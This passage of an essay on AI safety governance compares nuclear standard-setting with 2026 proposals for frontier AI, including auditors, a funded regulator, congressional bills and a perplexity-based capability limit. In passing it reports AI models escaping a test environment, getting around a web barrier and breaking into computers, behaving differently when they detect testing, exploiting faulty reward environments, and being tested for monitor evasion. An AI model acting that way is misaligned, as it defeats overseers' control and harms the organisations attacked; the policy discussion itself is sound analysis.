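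At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force added deadlines. Each company must form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, then write its control standards and set up its independent committee by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the same dates. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they will check. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, relaying an American report, wrote that nobody had fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover (*白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面*, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

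The accord still has some practical force, since an auditor who finds a weak control will at least have to report it to directors who can act on it. But the companies already had several of these practices, which had not prevented problems that summer. In August OpenAI disclosed that a model behind a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face had got around a barrier meant to keep it off the web. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

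### A regulator that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed a different arrangement on 14 July. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American stockbrokers fund and which polices them under the supervision of a federal agency. Developers would submit models up to thirty days before release for tests of their ability to hack, help with biological weapons or deceive. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but once the process was shown to work, it would be required for releasing a model in the United States. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan.

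Three policy specialists examined the idea that month in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. One had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer and another NIST's chief AI adviser. They thought the form could work, but that whether anyone trusted it would depend on several unsettled details.

Money is the most obvious problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. FINRA tries to avoid this by giving public members a majority on its board, but they can acquire conflicts of interest too. Access is another problem, because evaluators currently see a model only if its developer agrees, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. An organisation with early access to every frontier model would also be one of the world's most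 tempting targets for spies.

Their remedy is to split up the work so that AI companies can pay for shared testing equipment but do not fund the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean.

That rule would have blocked ASME's nuclear vessel code, which manufacturers helped draft and which served well. But ASME's members could test a weld and agree on the result. The council's specialists say there is "no settled science" of assessing frontier models, so a company's preferences can more easily influence the result. That makes the case for independent funding stronger in AI than it was for pressure vessels, though it leaves open who would provide the funding.

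### The Paris Call

On 9 November, governments and companies meeting in France signed the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and a public collection of testing methods and results. Developers also promised to have a way of shutting down models under their control, even during training.

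The signatories undertake to ensure "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this means little in a country whose authorities have set none. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company could sign this commitment without changing anything it does. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

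The list of signatories to the Paris Declaration is unsettled. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), Canada's announcement listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and said others could still join. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the declaration and the White House accord.

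Under the Paris Call, as under the international nuclear standards, governments remain responsible for enforcement. But the IAEA has committees of regulators who turn general principles into detailed guides, whereas the Paris signatories have so far promised to build on existing networks of AI institutes, which have much less experience of reaching agreement.

### Three bills in Congress

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had passed committees in the House of Representatives over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators told Stanciuc (2026), for *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, that none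 of these proposals was advancing.

The proposals had become more detailed by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
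|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who would test models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main control | Evaluation and a power to block, without binding federal safety standards | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards before the company uses or releases them |

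Schiff's bill comes closest to nuclear licensing. Hashim and colleagues consider it a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. Supporters of outside verifiers argue that no legislature can keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea, supported the original FRONTIER Act in its sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. He wanted verifiers to compete for business and be accountable for real-world outcomes. But competition could also make verifiers lenient if developers choose their own.

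The SAFE AI Act would give government more of the judgement. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit the resources that go into a new model, and could require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, it could bar a company from fully automating its AI research.

The act's weak point is that most of it would take 18 months to come into force, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. CAISI would also need many more people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a similar plan for checks before release is only as strong as the agency's ability to keep up with every new model. It adds that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing might be faster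 and more independent than building a private industry of assessors.

### Is this a fight between the parties?

The three main bills in Congress have only partial bipartisan support. They have one Republican sponsor between them, and Obernolte's name is missing from the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says the two are still talking. Republican leaders have led the attempts to override state laws. If Democrats pass a bill after they take control of Congress in January, a Republican president will decide whether to sign it.

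But many of the important disputes have been within the parties. Almost every Senate Republican joined the 99 to 1 vote to remove the moratorium, and one of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, offered the amendment. In September, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was pressing his own leaders to hold a vote on a safety bill he had written with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Among Democrats, Newsom vetoed a bill his own party had passed, and Hochul softened another.

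The safety campaign also has conservative supporters. The advocacy group ARI (2026) published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included Common Cause and Public Citizen, both favoured by liberals, and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The coalition wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding standards, and wanted states to keep the right to set stricter ones.

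Republican and Democratic voters are closer together on AI than their representatives are. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup survey that spring, 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. They differed more on whether to trust the United States to regulate AI well. In the Pew survey, 54 percent of Republicans but only 36 percent of Democrats had at least some trust that it would. Since a Republican held the presidency, this difference may have reflected views of Trump as much as of AI policy. Both surveys came before the incidents of 2026. A newer poll, which Hashim and colleagues summarise, found that voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

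Political groups are raising money to fight over AI regulation despite agreement among voters. Leading the Future, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who later signed the White House accord. It opposes strict state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

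The industry is therefore divided too, and a company's position can be hard to classify. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been passing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

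In 1956 the parties divided fairly neatly over public versus private power, and hardly anyone outside the AEC argued about safety standards. The parties are not so neatly divided over AI safety, but far more people argue about it.

### What specialists still settle

Most of the political argument is about who decides: Washington or the states, government or private inspectors, the companies or someone else. Few politicians have proposed a number for how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or said how testers should measure it. Specialists still settle those questions in the companies' frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum's reports and the institutes' tests. They also write the international management standards, which attract little public interest, as was true of the boiler code.

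The detailed measures in the European code also belong here. Independent experts wrote them, but in a process with a thousand participants and under a law that politicians had already passed. The code is the clearest recent case of experts writing AI safety standards, and it came after the political contest had started.

The people who set the threshold for a frontier model usually work for the company that wants to release it. On the American radiation committee of 1954, by contrast, one member in 21 represented manufacturers. Company staff may set thresholds carefully, and Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4 put extra costs on Anthropic. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company chose a threshold for safety or for its own convenience.

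The SAFE AI Act would take these decisions away from the companies, but the new regulator would still have to find people who know how to make them. Specialists at the Council on Foreign Relations warn that the scarcest resource will be people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that more and more of them work for private companies. In the 1950s, almost everyone who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, so the government at least employed its own experts.

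## Could AI safety experts repeat the nuclear pattern?

Several researchers think AI could borrow the methods of nuclear safety, even if private companies employ many of the experts.

### What AI could borrow

Reactor applicants had to show that a plant was safe enough, without the AEC having to prove it dangerous. In 2024, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues proposed the same rule for AI, called "affirmative safety" (Hatz 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). A developer would have to show that its work keeps certain risks below thresholds set in advance, so missing evidence would count against the developer. Anthropic applied similar logic to itself when it gave Claude Opus 4 extra protections without proof that the model was dangerous.

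Thresholds are useful only if someone has decided which dangers to look for. Judge and colleagues, who compared several high-risk fields in 2025, want developers and regulators to decide the categories of risk and the acceptable levels in advance. According to Hatz's summary, they also want a single outside body with a clear mandate and its own deep technical expertise. Where feasible, it would use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. This would be hard to do for a frontier model because nobody has written a full specification of what one should do.

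Ortega, also writing in 2025, wants developers to decide in advance which events they must report. The nuclear industry learned the value of this at Three Mile Island, where the operators had never received a warning that the same valve fault had occurred at another plant.

Companies could also inspect one another, as nuclear utilities do through INPO. Simpson and colleagues draw lessons from voluntary safety schemes in nuclear power and aviation, and use them to make recommendations for AI industry bodies and regulators. Bhardwaj's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026) described AI companies as hostages of one another, much as Rees had described the utilities.

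Each nuclear utility had a reason to want the others to be careful, and AI companies do too. But in Bhardwaj's account, AI companies may also feel compelled to follow a reckless rival. Unlike most utilities in 1979, they compete for the same customers.

The IAEA is the usual model for international control of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI recommended it to the US Senate as a precedent in May 2023. Supporters want a similar agency to set standards, carry out inspections and promote safe uses. But Hatz finds that most analyses of the idea also stress its limits, including that the IAEA itself has had trouble with enforcement and that software is harder to monitor than uranium.

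The best argument for copying the nuclear pattern is that the reactor experts also knew little at first. The 1948 distance formula rested on an imagined accident, and Beck's thyroid limit was arbitrary. The experts wrote down rough standards, argued about them and changed them, and AI specialists could do the same.

AI specialists can test their systems more easily than nuclear specialists could. A developer can put the same dangerous request to a model thousands of times, while the AEC licensed large reactors without ever testing their emergency cooling at full scale. However, models sometimes detect that they are being tested, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects this to become more common in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Unlike reactor parts, a model that detects a test may behave differently because of it.

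### Software, speed and private control

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) sets out three differences between AI and nuclear technology. AI has far more uses than nuclear fission. It doesn't need a scarce ingredient, such as enriched uranium, that governments can withhold. A slightly better model gives a country a slight advantage, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes its position completely.

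The second point is the strongest objection to an AI version of the IAEA. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, and a few companies dominate their production, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them into China. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Baker, whose 2023 work Hatz reviews, is more hopeful and thinks inspectors could verify an AI treaty if they focused on hardware.

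These objections concern the spread of weapons, so they are weaker against domestic safety standards. A government licensing roughly five frontier developers would not have to track every chip in the world. It would still have to worry about models with published weights, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep and modify it. AI Frontiers favors bodies like the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. Specialists do much of the work in those bodies too, so this preference counts against the nuclear model but not against expert standards.

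The generality of AI models is a bigger problem for the people who write the standards. A power reactor makes heat, so its reviewers could concentrate on what would happen if the core lost its cooling. A frontier model may both write software and answer medical questions. Reviewers may learn nothing about one use from a test of the other, and customers will find uses that no reviewer thought of.

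The speed of AI development makes this worse. ASME's special committee took eight years to write its nuclear code, but the vessels it covered changed slowly enough that the code was still useful when it came out. AI standards can go out of date much sooner. A California law that took effect in January 2026 uses a threshold of 10^26 training calculations to identify the most advanced models. That December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than that, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

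The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich notes in the RWTH Aachen commentary that states held most of the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, while industry drives AI. She gives less weight to another common objection, that Hiroshima gave the world a shared fear of nuclear weapons and AI has had no such event. She thinks it is too simple to claim that the shock convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several leaders doubted that anyone could stop it, and it took more than a decade to create the IAEA.

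### Does the comparison have to be close?

Sophia Hatz, a researcher at Uppsala University, thinks critics of the comparison often miss its purpose. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that draw on nuclear history to give advice about AI, and followed up their references. She sorted the resulting 43 works by the problem they address: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, or safety regulation within a country.

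Hatz finds that these authors use nuclear history in several ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. They borrow concepts such as deterrence to describe how AI rivalry differs from the Cold War, and they look for mistakes to avoid. They point to bold plans from the 1940s, such as international ownership of dangerous nuclear activities, to show that serious people once considered such measures. Hatz also counts it as a useful lesson when a successful nuclear policy turns out to be unsuitable for AI.

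This is a fair defence, though her method favours it. She left out works on the analogy that didn't study a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, or that made no recommendations for AI. Those criteria make sense for a review of lessons, but people who find a comparison useless seldom write a long study of it. Her review also can't show whether the advice works, since hardly anyone has tried it. The works on domestic safety regulation are the most relevant to reactor standards, and she describes them as relatively new and "quite optimistic".

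Her defence also doesn't cover the claim that AI experts could repeat what the nuclear experts did. People can learn from the AEC's secrecy however much AI differs from a reactor, but predicting that AI specialists will settle their standards before politicians get involved depends on the circumstances being similar.

### The seven conditions in late 2026

Seven conditions may have helped the nuclear experts take the lead. AI meets only one of them fully.

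| Condition | Does AI meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm | Partly | People can count incidents, but there is no unit of danger |
| Agreed worst accident | No | Lists of catastrophes exist, but no shared way to calculate one |
| Few organisations under government influence | Half | Few frontier developers, nearly all of them private |
| Restricted information | Yes | Companies hold it |
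| Low public attention | No | Polls, election money and hundreds of bills |
| Friendly legislature | No in the United States, partly in Europe | Congress has rival bills and no equivalent of the Joint Committee |
| Industry that wants rules | Partly | Some companies ask for limits while they or their leaders oppose others |

AI has begun to cause observable harm. OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers in 2026, and Bhardwaj mentions a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. Investigators can count such break-ins and estimate what they cost. The disasters that most worry specialists have not happened, so specialists have to estimate them from tests. Reactor reviewers were in the same position in 1955, but the radiation committees had decades of burns and cancers to study.

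There is less agreement about the worst accident. California's law defines a catastrophe mainly by its results, whereas the nuclear reviewers also agreed on a sequence of events, from a broken pipe to a calculated radiation dose at the plant's fence. The closest equivalent in AI is a trial of whether a model helps people plan a biological attack. Specialists have many scenarios for a model escaping human control, but no standard one. Pachocki wrote of the next generation of models, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

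Frontier AI development is at least as concentrated as reactor development was. But the AEC owned the fuel and employed or paid the experts, while the US government in December 2026 relied mainly on a voluntary accord and tests that developers had agreed to.

AI most clearly meets the condition of restricted information, but its secrecy differs from that of the 1950s. The AEC kept documents from the public but let cleared scientists at its own laboratories and contractors read one another's work. AI companies also keep secrets from one another. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that until November 2026 frontier developers almost never published how well their models performed at the end of the first stage of training. Company secrecy therefore keeps outsiders away but leaves experts with little shared record on which to build standards.

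The public is paying attention to AI, and Congress is not leaving it to one friendly committee. The European Union comes closer to the nuclear pattern because it left the details of its AI law to independent experts, but those experts had to work with about a thousand participants.

Industry demand for standards is harder to judge. Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). On 30 November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked AI developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. They argued that a cautious company falls behind without shared rules. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models that September, after an AI agent escaped its test environment, and that the pause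 had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But Brockman had also backed the political committee that opposes strict state AI laws. Reactor manufacturers behaved similarly in 1961, when they welcomed guidance and then rewrote it.

The conditions did not matter equally, so counting how many AI meets would be misleading. For the first dose limits and the vessel code, experts relied mainly on long practical experience and a lack of outside interest. AI has neither advantage, and the condition it meets best had the least to do with the merit of the experts' work.

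AI specialists can therefore no longer finish setting standards before the political debate starts. They could still write standards during a political dispute, as the AEC's staff did with the siting rule, but they would need a measurement that the rival sides accept.

### Is there an AI equivalent of the rem?

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and use it in shared safety standards.

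A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a model reads a sentence of four tokens and had given the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16. The perplexity comes from multiplying these and taking a root:

- The product is 1/256.
- With four tokens, take the fourth root of 256, which is 4.
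- The perplexity is 4, so on average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens.

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text.

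OpenAI's GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.90, which is a perplexity of about 2.5. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, where the perplexity is almost exactly 2 and the typical probability a model gives to the correct token has risen from about 41 percent to 50 percent. He thinks better prediction is the main source of surprising new abilities, even though this improvement sounds small.

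Pachocki suggested that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until they can understand and monitor their models better. He wants the industry to name a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This is structured like a reactor permit, in which the applicant may proceed only after answering the reviewers' questions. A week later, Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity as a measure. As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule.

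#### Different companies, different units

Perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 900 on a page. The first splits the page into 1,000 tokens, so its loss is 0.90 per token. The second splits it into 1,250 tokens, so its loss is 0.72. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.80 per token would stop only the second, although both predict the page equally well.

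Davidmanheim pointed out within hours that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so it would look closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. They seem to be right about the adjustment, because dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of tokens would give the two models in the example the same score.

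The companies also measure loss on different texts, so only the shapes of their published curves are comparable. Radiation researchers had similar trouble comparing measurements before they adopted the roentgen. A shared test should be possible. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated perplexity for 19 models on common sets of web pages, computer code and other text, all of it newer than the models' training data. The different kinds of text gave similar results.

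#### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's own loss figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for what a finished model can do. Faisal gives the figures:

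| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while the loss barely changed. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive Claude models also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

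OpenAI's history supports the same point over a longer period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. During those years, nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later training. Loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, so a limit on loss would matter more in 2026 than in 2024.

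Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat. According to 凤凰网, he thinks a company could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that do appear.

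The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this the riskier stage, because a model can learn to earn its rewards in ways that nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for its models and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Anthropic competes with OpenAI, so Kaplan's preferences deserve some suspicion, especially as the capability scores are Anthropic's own. But his main argument uses OpenAI's loss figures, and independent work supports it. Ivanov found that among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. As Ivanov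 says, this might still be worth doing. The effect could be smaller, because companies would put more effort into whatever the limit didn't cover.

A more basic problem is that perplexity is an average. If a model predicts 999 tokens of a 1,000-token safety manual with near certainty but gets one wrong, giving the correct token a probability of 0.4, its perplexity on the manual is about 1.001. That is almost perfect, even if the model predicted "open" where the correct word was "close". *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves something similar. If a compact model of the usual type predicts a sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong with very low perplexity. This matters less for a limit that averages over a large amount of text, but it shows that perplexity measures confidence as well as correctness.

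#### Closer to a roentgen

The roentgen measured only the effect of X-rays on air, while the rem accounts for harm to the body, and researchers later linked it to an expected number of cancers. Perplexity is at best like the roentgen, because it measures one input to a model's abilities and nobody has a factor that converts it into harm. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity score.

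The radiation committees set a limit in 1934 without such a factor, and it did some good. But they had seen what large doses did to people and could choose a number well below those doses. A committee setting a perplexity limit in 2026 would not know whether 0.70 was far below the dangerous level or already past it.

Kaplan wants to use other measurements alongside the loss. Faisal lists a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the numbers. The evasion test is closer to a real danger than perplexity is, but it is harder to standardise because the result depends on which monitor the testers use and how hard they try.

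In reply to Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that developers should cap computing power or wait before using new models, rather than limit capabilities. If developers only held back their strongest models, they would keep accumulating better methods, and a rival who stole those methods could end the slowdown overnight. Kaplan's measurements could support a delay before using new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a delay for their use in AI research.

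### Do the experts agree with one another?

Haas thought experts had influence as long as they shared standards for judging what is true. AI safety researchers could share those standards and still disagree about limits. For example, two researchers might agree on which study of how models deceive their monitors is better designed, but disagree about how much deception should stop a release. Even if the whole field agreed, it could be wrong, as radiologists were when they believed there was a harmless dose of radiation.

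Two leading specialists, Pachocki and Kaplan, both want developers to slow down when they cannot monitor their models, and both published data that their companies had kept secret. Their disagreement over the perplexity measurement resembles the dispute between Beck and the Safeguards Committee over siting numbers, which ended in a usable rule. But Pachocki and Kaplan are only two people, from companies that already accept the danger. Davidmanheim wanted a full stop to training until there were agreed rules, while AI Frontiers in 2025 described it as uncertain whether AI's help with weapons of mass destruction was a real risk.

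### Should experts settle the standards first?

Even if specialists could set AI safety standards before politicians debate them, it isn't obvious that they should. The practical case is good, because legislators will want to pass something quickly after a serious accident and will do better if a tested standard is ready. Congress lacked useful expert advice when it set its 1957 liability limit for reactors, and it chose the figure largely by splitting the difference.

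When experts set a safety standard, they also decide how much risk other people should bear. Altman and Brockman seem to recognise this, since Constantin reports that they want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Yet they propose limits that AI developers would agree among themselves, and Pachocki's milestone would require somebody to judge when monitoring is good enough. That judgement is partly what Weinberg called a trans-scientific question, and the people best placed to make it would be waiting to release a product.

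Dividing up the work of setting a standard would be better than a vague call for public involvement, which wouldn't fix this because most people don't want to debate how to count tokens. Specialists should choose the unit and the test, publish the method, and estimate the risk with honest margins of error. A body that answers to voters should then decide how much risk is tolerable and explain why in plain language.

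Suppose, using invented figures, that testers estimate releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack from 10 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. Specialists can argue about whether the increase is really 2 in 10,000 or 20 in 10,000. But a biologist's opinion should count no more than anyone else's on whether an increase of 2 in 10,000 is worth the medical research that the model would speed up.

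Britain's HSE came fairly close to this with its policy on tolerable risk, and so did the NRC with its safety goals. Voters did not choose the figures in either case, but they could see them and complain about them.

The separation will never be complete. The slope of Farmer's curve contained a value judgement, even though the curve looked like engineering. AI experts will make similar judgements when they decide which dangers to test for, and outsiders will notice only if they have their own specialists. The hearings on emergency cooling showed that outsiders can find out a lot when they can question an agency's staff and read its memos. An AI regulator could let outside groups question its testers and pay for some of the technical help those groups need. It could also name the experts who disagree with the majority and publish their reasons.

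Companies would still hold much of the evidence. In a 2024 study that Hatz covers, Stein and colleagues suggest that private auditors could examine a company's security and management under public supervision, while a public body tests the models itself where safety depends on the result. Some details of hacking tests would have to stay secret, but publishing the threshold, the kind of test and the number of experts who dissented would help a hacker very little.

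Finally, each number should have an expiry date. The AEC's "interim" siting guide of 1962 is still in the federal code. If an AI threshold lapsed after a year, the specialists would have to defend it again with new evidence, and the public would have a regular chance to object. Companies would dislike the uncertainty, and a deadlocked legislature might let a useful limit lapse. To prevent such a lapse, the old limit could stay in force until the responsible body votes in public to change it.
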